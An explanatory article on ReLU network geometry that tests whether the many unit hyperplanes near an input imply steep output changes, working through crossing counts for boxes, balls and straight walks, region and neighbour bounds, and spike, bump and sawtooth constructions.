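# How Sharply ReLU Networks Can Change Within Small Regions, and How Many Hyperplanes Lie Near an Input

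## ReLU networks, their hyperplanes and the argument to be tested

A ReLU network is an artificial neural network whose hidden units apply the rectified linear function, max(0, s), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Each hidden unit has a list of weights w and a bias b, and it outputs max(0, w·x + b), where x is the list of its inputs and w·x stands for w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d. The function a unit applies to w·x + b is called its activation function, and *Robustness of Deep ReLU Networks to Misclassification of High-Dimensional Data* (2026) describes the rectified linear function as currently the most popular one. The units form layers. The first hidden layer takes the network's input, such as the pixel values of an image, and each later layer takes the outputs of the layer before it. The output layer computes a weighted sum without rectification.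 Training adjusts the weights and biases until the outputs fit the data.

Since max(0, s) consists of two straight pieces, a network of such units is piecewise linear. It divides the input space into regions and computes a single affine function (linear plus a constant) on each. Much of the literature counts these regions to measure what a network can express. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014) showed in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* that the largest possible number grows exponentially with depth. The question here is instead whether having very many region boundaries close to a given input implies that the output can change very fast there.

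### A network with three hidden units

For one unit in the first layer, the inputs x with w·x + b = 0 form a hyperplane. This is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and a flat set of dimension d − 1 in d dimensions. The unit is off and outputs 0 on one side of the hyperplane, and on the other side it is on and its output rises with slope w.

Take two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and three hidden units:

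- unit 1 outputs max(0, x₁), and its line is the vertical axis, x₁ = 0;
- unit 2 outputs max(0, x₂), and its line is the horizontal axis, x₂ = 0;
- unit 3 outputs max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), and its line slants through the points (1, 0) and (0, 1).

Let the network's output f be unit 1 plus unit 2 minus twice unit 3. The activation pattern at an input is the list of which units are on and which are off. There are eight on/off combinations of three units, but only seven occur in this network.

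| Units on | Where in the plane | Output f | Slope of f |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | x₁ < 0, x₂ < 0 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| 1 | x₁ > 0, x₂ < 0, x₁ + x₂ < 1 | x₁ | (1, 0) |
| 2 | x₁ < 0, x₂ > 0, x₁ + x₂ < 1 | x₂ | (0, 1) |
| 1 and 2 | the triangle between the three lines | x₁ + x₂ | (1, 1) |
| 1 and 3 | x₁ > 0, x₂ < 0, x₁ + x₂ > 1 | 2 − x₁ − 2x₂ | (−1, −2) |
| 2 and 3 | x₁ < 0, x₂ > 0, x₁ + x₂ > 1 | 2 − 2x₁ − x₂ | (−2, −1) |
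| 1, 2 and 3 | x₁ > 0, x₂ > 0, x₁ + x₂ > 1 | 2 − x₁ − x₂ | (−1, −1) |

Unit 3 can never be on alone, because two negative numbers do not add up to more than 1. *On the number of response regions of deep feedforward networks* (Pascanu, Montúfar and Bengio, 2013) gives the number of regions formed by m lines, no two parallel and no three meeting at a point, as m(m − 1)/2 + m + 1, which is 7 for three lines.

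In the triangle the network computes x₁ + x₂, and beyond the slanted line it computes 2 − x₁ − x₂. On the line itself x₁ + x₂ equals 1, so both formulas give 1 and the output does not jump. Along the diagonal, the output rises from 0.8 at (0.4, 0.4) to 1 at (0.5, 0.5), then falls back to 0.8 at (0.6, 0.6). The slope changes from (1, 1) to (−1, −1) at the line, and a point where the slope changes in this way is called a kink. The output of a ReLU network never jumps, because sums and compositions of continuous functions are continuous. "Sharp", for such a network, can therefore only mean steep, with a large change of output over a short distance.

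The slope in each region of the table is the sum of the contributions of the units that are on there. Each unit contributes its weight vector w times its output weight a, the factor that multiplies its output in the final sum, so crossing one unit's line adds or removes that unit's a·w. Unit 3 has w = (1, 1) and a = −2, so crossing its slanted line towards the "on" side changes the slope by (−2, −2), whichever two regions the line separates there. Three such jumps therefore determine the slopes of all seven regions. Pascanu and colleagues note more generally that a network's linear pieces are not independent, because they share parameters.

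A hyperplane does not always produce a kink. Two units that output max(0, s) and max(0, −s) have the same hyperplane, but if the network subtracts the second from the first, the result is s, which has no kink. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, take account of such cancellations and list six differing definitions of "linear region" from the literature. Here the term means a connected set of inputs on which the network computes one linear function. A linear region can contain several activation patterns, but Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, proved that for typical weights the number of regions and the number of patterns are very similar.

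### Why the surfaces of deeper units bend

A unit in a second hidden layer also switches on where its weighted sum passes zero, but its inputs are the outputs of the first layer, which are piecewise linear functions of the network's input. If we add a fourth unit to the example, fed by the first three with weights 1, 1 and −2 and with bias −0.5, it outputs max(0, f − 0.5), so its surface is the set of points where f = 0.5.

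The table gives this surface region by region. In the triangle, the surface follows the line x₁ + x₂ = 0.5. Where only unit 1 is on, it follows the vertical line x₁ = 0.5, and where only unit 2 is on, it follows the horizontal line x₂ = 0.5. The three pieces join into one path that comes up from below, turns at (0.5, 0), turns again at (0, 0.5) and runs off to the left. Each turn is on the line of a first-layer unit, because the formula for f changes only there. Beyond the slanted line, f falls again and a second path appears, which passes through (1.5, 0) and (0, 1.5) and never touches the first. The fourth unit is on between the two paths.

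The "hyperplane" of a single deeper unit can bend and can come in separate parts, as *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam, 2018) illustrates with small networks. Hanin and Rolnick state that, for all weights outside a set of measure zero, a deeper unit's surface coincides with a single flat hyperplane inside each activation region of the earlier layers, so it can bend only where it meets the surface of an earlier unit. *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (Gaines and Bi, 2026) gives an example with three units followed by one, in which the last unit's surface closes into a ring of six segments.

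A degenerate case would arise if the fourth unit had bias 0. Its weighted sum would then equal f, which is zero on the whole lower left quadrant, so the set where the sum is zero would include a solid area. *On transversality of bent hyperplane arrangements* (2020) discusses such cases and the conditions that exclude them.

Larger networks have the same structure in more dimensions. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) includes a two-dimensional slice through the 40,768-dimensional input space of one layer of the image classifier InceptionV1, divided by the boundaries of all later layers.

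### Slope, steepness and small changes of input

The input gradient, shown in the last column of the table, is the slope of the output with respect to the input at a given point. Its length is the rate at which the output changes in the steepest direction. The Lipschitz constant over a set of inputs is the largest ratio of output change to input change between any two points of the set. For a ReLU network on a convex set, such as a cube, it equals the length of the longest input gradient among the linear regions that the set overlaps. Over the whole plane, the three-unit network has a Lipschitz constant of √5, about 2.24, which is the length of the gradient where unit 3 and exactly one other unit are on.

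A kink can change the gradient's direction without making the output steeper. At the ridge of the roof, for example, the gradient reverses, but its length is √2 (about 1.41) on both sides.

A network can also be steep where it has no kink. Suppose that a network is linear around an input with a thousand coordinates, and that its slope is 0.1 in each of them. Changing every coordinate by 0.01, in the direction that increases the output, raises the output by 1000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 1. This kind of effect is relevant to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has changed slightly, by a search, so that the network's answer changes although a person would see no relevant difference. These examples were at first attributed to the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks, perhaps together with too little regularisation (any device in training that holds a network back from fitting its data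 too freely). That explanation closely resembles the argument below. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) argues that it is unnecessary, because linear behaviour in a space of many dimensions is enough to produce such examples.

The most common form of regularisation that acts on the weights is weight decay, which adds a penalty of (λ/2) times the sum of the squared weights to the training error, where λ sets the strength. In plain gradient descent with step size η, this has the same effect as multiplying every weight by 1 − ηλ at each step, and that shrinking is also called weight decay. *Intrinsic dimensionality and generalization properties of the R-norm inductive bias* traces the practice to papers of 1987 and 1988.

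### What it means for hyperplanes to be near an input

Only something with extent can cross a hyperplane, and an input is a single point. It lies on one side or the other, and an input drawn at random from a continuous distribution has probability zero of lying exactly on the hyperplane. People sometimes say that an input "crosses" thousands of hyperplanes, but this loose phrase can refer to any of three exact questions, whose answers can differ widely.

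A count of the hyperplanes near an input is meaningful only for a specified set around that input, such as a box or a ball. The box of half-side ε contains every input that differs from the given one by at most ε in each coordinate, and the ball of radius r contains every input within straight-line distance r. For the three-unit network and the input (0.5, 0.2), the box with ε = 0.18 stretches from 0.32 to 0.68 in x₁ and from 0.02 to 0.38 in x₂. Neither axis enters this box, but the slanted line cuts off its upper right corner, where the coordinates add up to 1.06, so the count is one. The ball of radius 0.18 around the same input meets none of the lines, so its count is zero.

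The distance from an input x to a first-layer unit's hyperplane is |w·x + b| divided by the length of w. From (0.5, 0.2), the distances to the three lines are 0.5, 0.2 and about 0.21, so the nearest is the horizontal axis, which the box above does not reach. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) extends this calculation to deep networks. It divides the absolute value of each unit's weighted sum (bias included) by the length of that sum's gradient at x, and takes the smallest result over all units. This gives the distance to the nearest surface even though the surfaces can bend, because no unit switches before that surface and the network is linear up to it.

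The straight path from the input (0.5, 0.2) to the input (1.5, −0.2) meets two hyperplanes, the horizontal axis and the slanted line. A straight path meets a flat hyperplane at most once, unless it runs along the hyperplane, but it can meet a bent one repeatedly. For example, the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) meets the fourth unit's bent hyperplane at (0.25, 0.25) and again at (0.75, 0.75).

### The argument

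The argument then has four steps.

1. Each ReLU unit gives a hyperplane in input space, flat for the first layer and bent for later ones.
2. In a network with enough units, tens of thousands of these hyperplanes pass through the unit cube, the set of inputs whose coordinates all lie between 0 and 1.
3. The slope of the output may change at each of them.
4. So the output can fluctuate very quickly, even if weight decay keeps the weights small.

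The clause about small weights has a real basis. Dividing w and b by ten leaves the solutions of w·x + b = 0 unchanged, so the hyperplane does not move. The number of hyperplanes stays the same, but the jump a·w shrinks. The argument has a gap here, because the number of hyperplanes alone does not determine how the jumps add up. Ten thousand jumps of size 0.01 could change the slope from 0 to 100 if they all pointed the same way, or leave it near 0 if they cancelled.

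Definitions and algebra are enough to check whether each unit, apart from the exceptions already noted, has a hyperplane. We need geometry to determine whether tens of thousands of these hyperplanes pass through the cube and, less obviously, whether a cube of that size counts as a small neighbourhood when the inputs have hundreds of coordinates. For trained networks, we can also measure how close the hyperplanes lie to actual inputs. To judge the claim about changes of slope, we need to know the size and direction of the jumps, which theorems describe for networks with random weights and experiments can check.

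The word "can" in the conclusion is ambiguous. It may mean that some choice of weights makes the output fluctuate fast, which an explicit construction would be enough to show. It may mean that small weights do not prevent this, which can be tested against theorems that bound a network's steepness by the size of its weights. Or it may mean that networks fluctuate this way after ordinary training. Settling that requires measuring input gradients, estimating Lipschitz constants and running adversarial searches on networks trained with and without weight decay.

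## Geometry: how many hyperplanes pass through a cube around an input

### The crossing test

Take a first-layer unit with weights w and bias b, and a box of half-side ε around the input x. Every point of the box has the form x + δ, where each coordinate of δ lies between −ε and ε. At that point the unit's weighted sum is (w·x + b) + w·δ, so everything depends on how large w·δ can get. It is largest at the corner where each δᵢ equals ε times the sign of wᵢ, because no product wᵢδᵢ is then negative, and its value there is ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|). At the opposite corner it has the same size with a minus sign, and it takes every value in between on the way from one corner to the other. The hyperplane therefore passes through the box exactly when

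|w·x + b| ≤ ε (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|).

In a ball of radius r, δ can point in any direction, but its length is at most r. Now w·δ is largest when δ points along w, and its value is r times the length of w. The hyperplane passes through the ball exactly when

|w·x + b| ≤ r √(w₁² + w₂² + … + w_d²).

For the slanted line of the three-unit network and the input (0.5, 0.2), the left-hand side is 0.3. At radius 0.18, the right-hand side is 0.36 for the box and about 0.25 for the ball, so the line cuts the box but misses the ball.

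The smallest cube around x that touches the hyperplane w·x + b = 0 has a half-side of |w·x + b| divided by the sum of the absolute weights, as described in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (2018). *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein, 2018) proves the general rule for a whole family of distances and extends it to deep networks, where it gives the distance to the nearest surface. Beyond that surface the slopes of deeper units can change, so the rule no longer determines exactly which other deep surfaces enter the cube. The counts below are for the first layer, while the evidence for deeper layers comes from theorems on random weights and measurements on trained networks.

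The sum of absolute weights is at least the length of w and at most √d times that length. It equals the length when only one weight is nonzero, and √d times the length when all weights have the same absolute value.

### The unit cube

The unit cube is the box of half-side ½ around the point whose coordinates all equal ½. With zero bias, the test for this box is |w₁ + … + w_d| ≤ |w₁| + … + |w_d|, which is true for any weights because a zero-bias hyperplane always contains the origin, a corner of the cube. The hyperplane also enters the interior if the inequality is strict, which requires at least one positive and one negative weight.

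Suppose that each weight is positive or negative with probability ½, independently of the others. The hyperplane misses the interior when all d weights have the same sign, which happens with probability 2^(1−d). This probability is one half in two dimensions and 1/512 in ten, where about 98 of 50,000 hyperplanes would miss. In 20 dimensions the expected number of misses is below one. For a greyscale image of 28 × 28 pixels, d is 784 and the probability is about 2 × 10^(−236), so practically all 50,000 hyperplanes pass through the cube.

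The second step of the argument is therefore right for a random first layer without biases, but the unit cube is too large to represent the area near an input with 784 coordinates. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the cube contains every possible image. Its diagonal has length √784 = 28, and two images with independent, uniformly random pixels are typically √(784/6), or about 11.4, apart. A unit whose hyperplane missed the cube would be on for all images or off for all of them, so it would add no kink anywhere in the data. Nearly every hyperplane passes through the cube, but this shows only that nearly every unit switches somewhere in the input domain.

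Only large biases can move hyperplanes out of the cube. Over the cube, w·z ranges from the sum of the negative weights to the sum of the positive ones. For 784 standard Gaussian weights, these two sums are near −313 and 313, and they vary by about 16 from unit to unit. A unit's hyperplane passes through the cube if −b lies between its two sums. If the biases are uniformly random between −100 and 100, all 50,000 hyperplanes still cross the cube. If they are uniformly random between −3,130 and 3,130, about 5,000 do.

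### A small box, a small ball and a straight walk

To examine a small neighbourhood, we use the same 50,000 units, with independent standard Gaussian weights and zero bias, and an image x whose 784 pixels are uniformly random between 0 and 1. The first box around x has half-side 0.01, so no pixel changes by more than one per cent of the full range.

For a fixed x, the weighted sum w·x is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation equal to the length of x. The average squared pixel is ⅓, so this length is close to √(784/3), about 16.2. The mean absolute value of a standard Gaussian is √(2/π), about 0.798, so the sum of absolute weights is close to 784 × 0.798, or 625. The hyperplane passes through the box if |w·x| is at most 0.01 × 625 = 6.25, which is 0.387 standard deviations. This happens with probability 0.30, so about 15,000 of the 50,000 hyperplanes pass through the box, give or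 take a hundred.

For the ball of radius 0.01, the length of w replaces the sum of absolute weights, and this length is close to √784 = 28. The threshold is then 0.28, or 0.0173 standard deviations, and the probability that a given hyperplane passes through the ball drops to 0.0138. About 690 hyperplanes pass through it.

A straight path from x to a random corner of the box changes every pixel by exactly 0.01, up or down at random, so its length is 0.01 × 28 = 0.28, which is 28 times the radius of the ball. *Dimension reduction by random hyperplane tessellations* (Plan and Vershynin, 2011) starts from the rule that the expected share of random zero-bias hyperplanes separating two points is the angle between the points, seen from the origin, divided by π. This is because each hyperplane cuts the plane containing the origin and both points in a line through the origin. Every direction of that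 line is equally likely, and the line separates the points if it falls inside the angle between them. The path is almost at right angles to x, so the angle between its endpoints is about 0.28/16.2 = 0.0173 radians. Dividing by π gives 0.0055, so the path crosses about 275 hyperplanes.

The same calculation gives a more extreme result for a 224 × 224 colour image, which has 150,528 coordinates across its three colour channels. The cube's half-side here is 1/255, one step on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255.

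| Set around x | 784 inputs, ε = 0.01 | 150,528 inputs, ε = 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Box of half-side ε | about 15,000 (30%) | about 48,200 (96%) |
| Ball of radius ε | about 690 (1.4%) | about 270 (0.5%) |
| Straight walk to a random corner of the box | about 275 (0.55%) | about 108 (0.2%) |

For the larger image, nearly every hyperplane passes through a box of images that no viewer could tell apart. But moving from the centre of that box to a random corner crosses only about one hyperplane in 460.

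Changing the assumptions changes the figures but not the pattern. A mostly dark image is a shorter vector, and hyperplanes through the origin are packed more densely near shorter vectors. At length 9 instead of 16.2, the box of half-side 0.01 would meet about 51% of the hyperplanes and the walk would meet about 1%. Adding biases spreads the hyperplanes out. Biases uniformly random between −100 and 100 did not change the count for the unit cube, but with them the small box meets about 3,100 hyperplanes, the ball about 140 and the walk about 56.

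### Why the counts differ so much

Both sides of the box test grow with the number of inputs d, but at different rates. The sum of absolute weights grows in proportion to d because all its terms are positive. The terms of the weighted sum w·x have mixed signs and largely cancel, so its typical size grows only with √d. Under the assumptions above, ε times the sum of absolute weights is about 1.38 × ε√d times the typical size of w·x, and the share of hyperplanes that meet the box depends only on this ratio. Half of the hyperplanes pass through the box when ε is about 0.49/√d, which is 0.017 for 784 inputs and 0.0013, a third of one brightness step, for 150,528 inputs.

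For small r, the share of hyperplanes that pass through the ball is about 1.38r in any dimension, because the length of w and the size of w·x both grow with √d. The share crossed on a straight walk from the input to a random corner of the box doesn't depend on d either. The corner is ε√d away and the input has length √(d/3), so the angle between them is about ε√3. A small box therefore meets about 2√d times as many hyperplanes as the walk, which is 56 times as many when d = 784.

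The box has 2^784 corners. If a unit's hyperplane enters the box, it can be reached by moving x to the corner whose signs match the unit's weights. That corner differs from unit to unit, so although all 15,000 hyperplanes are within reach of x, no single point in the box lies beyond all of them.

An adversarial search would choose its corner, so a random corner may be too gentle a test. The angle rule holds on average for each pair of points. Plan and Vershynin show that it also holds for all pairs at once, up to an error δ, if there are enough hyperplanes. They conjectured that a number proportional to δ^(−2) would be enough. Dirksen and Strachan (2025), in *A resolution of the Gaussian hyperplane tessellation conjecture on the sphere*, refute this by constructing a set of points for which the number has to grow as δ^(−3). The error would have to be well below 0.0055 to be useful here, and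 even at δ = 0.0055, δ^(−2) multiplied by 784 is about 26 million hyperplanes, far more than 50,000. Neither result therefore rules out a chosen walk that crosses more hyperplanes than average.

A cruder argument still limits how many hyperplanes a straight walk can cross. To cross a unit's hyperplane, the walk must change w·x by at least |w·x|. The squares of all 50,000 changes add up to at most the squared length of the walk times the squared largest singular value of the weight matrix (the most by which the matrix can stretch a vector). For a Gaussian matrix of this shape, that singular value is close to √50,000 + √784, about 252, so the squares add up to at most (252 × 0.28)², or roughly 5,000. Even if the walk crosses only the hyperplanes with the smallest |w·x|, it reaches this limit after about 4,500 of them. No straight walk from x inside the box can therefore cross more than about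 4,500 of the 15,000 hyperplanes that pass through the box. The true maximum is probably well below 4,500, since this bound assumes that one direction is ideal for crossing all of these hyperplanes.

*Non-Gaussian Hyperplane Tessellations and Robust One-Bit Compressed Sensing* (2018) notes that hyperplanes through the origin cannot separate two points on the same ray from the origin. Halving the brightness of an image therefore switches no zero-bias unit, even though it moves the image by a distance of 8, nearly 30 times the length of the walk above. With biases, the same change can switch units. *Sharp estimates on random hyperplane tessellations* (2022) studies Gaussian weights with uniformly random biases, where the share of hyperplanes separating two points is roughly proportional to the straight-line distance between them. *The Separation Capacity of Random Neural Networks* (2021) proves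 that, for biases between −λ and λ with λ large enough, the chance of separation is at least a constant times the distance divided by λ. With λ = 100, halving the brightness would switch about 1,600 of the 50,000 units.

The region around x also extends much farther in some directions than in others. The expected number of hyperplanes within distance r is about 69,000r, so the nearest one lies roughly 0.000014 from x. Along a random direction, the average distance between crossings is about 0.001, some 70 times as far. Some regions are longer still. *On the Number of Faces and Radii of Cells* (2021) cites an earlier result that M zero-bias hyperplanes always leave a region on the unit sphere with two points at a distance of order d/M. For the numbers used here, rescaled to an image of length 16.2, that is about 0.25 up to an unknown constant factor. The distance to the nearest hyperplane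 is how far the network stays linear in the worst direction, so it is a poor guide to how far it stays linear in others.

### How many regions one layer can make

The hyperplanes of one layer cut the input space into regions, and the largest possible number has an exact formula, which Thomas Zaslavsky published in 1975. For n hyperplanes in d dimensions it is

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d),

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s of the n hyperplanes. Three lines in the plane give 1 + 3 + 3 = 7, as in the three-unit network. If n is at most d, the sum runs over every possible choice and equals 2ⁿ, so every on/off combination occurs somewhere.

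Montúfar and colleagues state that the layer reaches this number if and only if its hyperplanes are in general position, which rules out coincidences such as parallel lines or three lines through one point. According to Hanin and Rolnick, hyperplanes with random weights and biases from any reasonable distribution are in general position. If all biases are zero, every hyperplane passes through the origin, so three lines make six regions instead of seven. In general, a layer with zero biases falls short of the maximum whenever it has more units than inputs.

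For 50,000 units and 784 inputs, the sum is about 10^1751. For 150,528 inputs it is 2^50,000, or about 10^15,051. No search could enumerate that many regions, but the counts are this large mostly because of the dimension. On a straight line, where d = 1, 50,000 hyperplanes make at most 50,001 pieces. On a flat two-dimensional slice the maximum is about 1.25 billion. With one hidden layer, the 50,000 jumps a·w also determine all the differences in slope between regions, as three jumps did for seven regions.

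Depth raises the maximum number of regions when the input has few dimensions, but can lower it when the input has many. Serra and colleagues prove that if the input dimension is at least the total number of units, a single layer can make strictly more regions than the same number of units split into several layers of equal width. A network with N units can have at most 2^N regions at any depth, and in this case the deep network cannot reach that bound. They attribute the loss to units that output zero in a region. These units pass no information on, so the next layer works with fewer dimensions there.

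### Neighbours, and the distance between regions

Two regions are neighbours if they share a face. Gaines and Bi prove that, in a fully connected network with d inputs, a region has on average at most 2d neighbours, which is the number of faces of a d-dimensional cube. This holds for any width and depth, and for all weights outside a set of measure zero. It was already known for networks with one layer. For 784 inputs the limit is 1,568 neighbours, however many units the network has.

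The proof counts the regions, R, and the faces between them, F. Each face belongs to two regions, so the average number of neighbours is 2F/R, and the claim amounts to F ≤ dR. Adding one unit to the last layer adds a surface made of flat pieces, one in each region it passes through, and each piece splits its region in two. If there are p pieces, R grows by p. F grows by p + q, because each piece is a new face and the surface also cuts q old faces in two. The new surface is a (d − 1)-dimensional space with p regions and q faces, so if the claim holds in d − 1 dimensions, q is at most (d − 1)p. F then grows by at most dp while R grows by p, so F ≤ dR remains true.

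The three-unit network has 7 regions and 9 faces, so a region has 2.6 neighbours on average. The fourth unit's surface has six straight pieces and cuts four old faces, which brings the totals to 13 regions and 19 faces and raises the average to 2.9. The limit in two dimensions is 4. Gaines and Bi show that the average always rises when the last layer gains a unit, and that for a single layer it tends to 2d. They also show that every region has at least as many neighbours as the smaller of d and the number of first-layer units.

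They enumerated all regions of small networks trained to tell apart three Gaussian clusters. With five inputs, where the limit is 10, regions had an average of 9.0 neighbours in a network with one layer of 16 units, and 9.8 in a network with four layers of 16 units, over about five million regions.

These are averages over regions, and an input is more likely to fall in some regions than in others. Gaines and Bi also looked at the regions containing 10,000 training examples from each of three real data sets, using a low-dimensional hidden layer as the input for the two image sets. Those regions tended to have more than 2d neighbours, which they could not fully explain. The theorem therefore does not cap the number of surfaces that border the region of a particular image. It does rule out the possibility, which the count of 15,000 might suggest, that every region borders a large share of all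 hyperplanes.

The second theorem bounds the number of faces between two regions. With one layer, a straight line from a point in the first region to a point in the second crosses each hyperplane at most once, so n units give at most n crossings. With two layers of m₁ and m₂ units, the line passes through at most m₁ + 1 regions of the first layer. The second-layer surfaces are flat within each of these regions, so the line crosses each surface at most once there, for a total of at most m₁ + (m₁ + 1)m₂ crossings. Repeating this argument for ℓ layers of at most m units, Gaines and Bi bound the number of faces between any two regions by (m + 1)^ℓ. This bound does not depend on the input dimension d, but their conference slides put the number of regions at up to the order of m^(ℓd).

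A straight path can cross the same bent surface several times, but it never returns to a region it has left, as *On the Expressive Power of Deep Neural Networks* (2016) notes. This is because the inputs that share an activation pattern form a convex set, and a line meets a convex set in a single interval.

The bound grows fast with depth. A single layer of 50,000 units allows 50,000 crossings, and two layers of 25,000 units allow about 625 million. The small trained networks stayed far below the bound. For four layers of 16 units, the bound is 17⁴ = 83,521, but the estimated largest distance between regions was about 81 with two inputs and 71 with five, even though the number of regions rose from about 2,100 to 5 million. These estimates are probably too high. Each is the midpoint between a lower and an upper limit, and for a single layer of 16 units the same method gives about 23, although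 the true distance cannot exceed 16.

Special weights can still make the distance grow exponentially with depth. Gaines and Bi give a one-input network with ℓ layers of two units each that has more than 2^ℓ linear regions. Because there is only one input, the regions are intervals on a line, and moving along the line crosses all of them.

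## Constructions: how few units it takes to make a sharp change

With hand-chosen weights, three units can make the output rise and fall arbitrarily fast, while a network of fifty thousand units can stay almost flat. The number of hyperplanes therefore does not determine how steep the output is.

### A spike from three units

Write relu(s) for max(0, s). For a network with a single input x, a spike of height h and half-width δ around 0 is

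f(x) = (h/δ) [relu(x + δ) − 2 relu(x) + relu(x − δ)].

With h = 1 and δ = 0.01, the factor in front is 100 and the three units switch on at −0.01, 0 and 0.01.

| Input | Units on | Output | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| x < −0.01 | none | 0 | 0 |
| −0.01 < x < 0 | the one at −0.01 | 1 + 100x | 100 |
| 0 < x < 0.01 | those at −0.01 and 0 | 1 − 100x | −100 |
| x > 0.01 | all three | 0 | 0 |

The output climbs from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 within an interval of length 0.02. The slope changes by 100, −200 and 100, which add up to zero, so the output is flat again after the spike. Halving δ doubles the slope without adding units, but it requires larger weights. By a scaling rule in *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets* (2019), halving a function's width doubles the least total weight that one hidden layer needs to represent it.

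A network with one hidden layer needs at least three units to make a spike. Two units give at most two kinks, and a continuous function that is zero outside the two kinks and linear between them is zero everywhere. Two units are enough for a step. The function (h/δ)[relu(x) − relu(x − δ)] rises from 0 to h over a distance δ and then stays at h.

The spike also works with many inputs if we replace x by u·x − t, where u is a vector of length one and t is a number. The three hyperplanes are then parallel and 0.01 apart. The output changes across them exactly as in the table and stays constant along them, so the spike becomes a wall that runs through the whole input space.

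### A bump that stays in one place

A second layer can cut the wall down to a bump around one input c:

f(x) = h · relu(1 − (|x₁ − c₁| + … + |x_d − c_d|)/δ).

Each absolute value takes two first-layer units, because |s| = relu(s) + relu(−s). The single second-layer unit has bias 1 and weight −1/δ on each of the 2d first-layer outputs. The network therefore has 2d + 1 units, or 1,569 for a greyscale image of 28 × 28 pixels.

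In two dimensions the bump is a four-sided pyramid whose base is a diamond with corners at distance δ from c along the axes. In d dimensions the output is positive only where the absolute changes in the coordinates sum to less than δ. The first-layer hyperplanes continue to infinity, but outside this set the second-layer unit is off, so the output has no kinks there.

Inside the set, the slope in each coordinate is h/δ or −h/δ, so the gradient has length h√d/δ on every linear piece. There are 2^d pieces, one for each combination of signs, which is about 10^236 when d = 784.

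The bump's size depends heavily on how we measure distance. With h = 1, δ = 0.01 and 784 inputs, the gradient has length 2,800, and the output drops from 1 to 0 if every pixel changes by 0.000013. To fit the bump to the box of half-side 0.01 from the previous section, we need δ = 784 × 0.01 = 7.84. The output is then 1 at the centre of the box and 0 at every corner, and the gradient has length 3.6. Changing a single pixel from black to white lowers the output by 0.13. This wider bump still covers a small part of the input space, since the pixel differences between two random images add up to about 261, compared with δ = 7.84.

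### Why the bump needs a second layer

With two or more inputs, no network with one hidden layer can compute a bump that is exactly zero outside a bounded set. In such a network, the slope jumps by the same amount, a·w, at every point of a unit's hyperplane. If several units share a hyperplane, their jumps add up to a total that is also the same everywhere on it. Each hyperplane extends beyond the bounded set, where the bump is zero and has no kinks, so its total jump must be zero everywhere. If every jump is zero, the function is affine, and an affine function that is zero outside a bounded set is zero everywhere. The argument fails with one input, because the hyperplane is a single point, which can lie inside the bump.

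Martinet and Bungert (2026), in *On the (non-)closedness of the set of ReLU networks*, give a local version of this argument. For any one-hidden-layer network f and any point P, f(P + v) − f(P − v) is linear in v when v is small. This fails for the two-dimensional pyramid at a corner of its diamond. Three creases, the two sides of the diamond and one ridge, meet at the corner and end there, whereas the creases of a one-hidden-layer network lie on full lines that pass through the point.

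Adding units to the single layer does not remove the obstacle. *A Function Space View* shows that one hidden layer would need infinite total weight to compute the same pyramid, even with infinitely many units, whereas two hidden layers compute it with finitely many units and finite weights. More generally, *Piecewise Linear Functions Representable with Infinite Width Shallow ReLU Neural Networks* (McCarty, 2023) proves that if one infinitely wide layer can compute a continuous piecewise linear function with finite total weight, then finitely many units can compute it too. One infinitely wide layer can compute some rounded bumps with finite total weight. An example with three inputs is (1 − r²)², where r is the distance from the centre and the function is zero beyond r = 1. The same formula needs infinite total weight with five inputs, because a bump must be smoother in higher dimensions to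 keep the total weight finite.

The limitation also holds for smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, so the ReLU's sharp corner is not its only cause. *Approximation capabilities of neural networks on unbounded domains* (2019) proves, for both kinds of activation, that a one-hidden-layer network cannot express any nonzero function with a finite integral over a half-plane. Each unit's output depends only on w·x + b, so it stays constant as x moves parallel to the unit's hyperplane.

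All these results concern exact bumps, but one layer can produce a sharp change that is nearly local. For example, with two inputs, 100 walls of half-width 0.01 and height 0.01 can cross at the same point, with their directions spread evenly over the half-circle. These 300 units produce an output of 1 at the crossing point and a slope of about 64 near it. At a distance of 0.5 from that point, the output is never more than 0.01. However, a ridge of height 0.01 continues along each wall forever, so an exact bump needs a second layer.

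### Repeated folding

Depth can also produce very many sharp changes in a row. The building block is the function

T(x) = relu(2 relu(x) − 4 relu(x − ½)),

which takes three units. It rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½ and falls back to 0 as x goes from ½ to 1. Beyond 1 the outer relu holds it at zero.

Feeding the output of T into another copy of T produces two teeth. As x goes from 0 to ½, T(x) goes from 0 to 1, so T(T(x)) rises and falls once. As x goes from ½ to 1, T(x) returns from 1 to 0, and T(T(x)) rises and falls again. Each further copy doubles both the number of teeth and the slope. With n + 1 copies, there are 2^n teeth, and the network uses 3n + 4 units, three per copy plus one output unit. Hanin and Rolnick give this count for a sawtooth construction that the computer scientist Matus Telgarsky published in 2015.

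For n = 10, 34 units produce 1,024 teeth on the unit interval. Each tooth is about 0.001 wide, with slope 2,048 on the way up and −2,048 on the way down. A single hidden layer would need at least 2,047 units to cut the interval into the same 2,048 pieces. The deep network needs only 34 because a unit in a later layer can switch at many points. In the last fold, the unit relu(s − ½) switches wherever the signal s from the previous fold passes through ½, which happens at 1,024 points between 0 and 1.

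No weight in the network is larger than 4. The steepness comes from eleven successive doublings, so a deep network can be very steep even if each of its weights is modest.

The sawtooth depends on nearly exact weights. Hanin and Rolnick greatly reduced its number of linear pieces by adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights and biases. They consider networks with close to the exponential maximum number of regions numerically unstable in general, because small random changes to the weights remove most of the regions.

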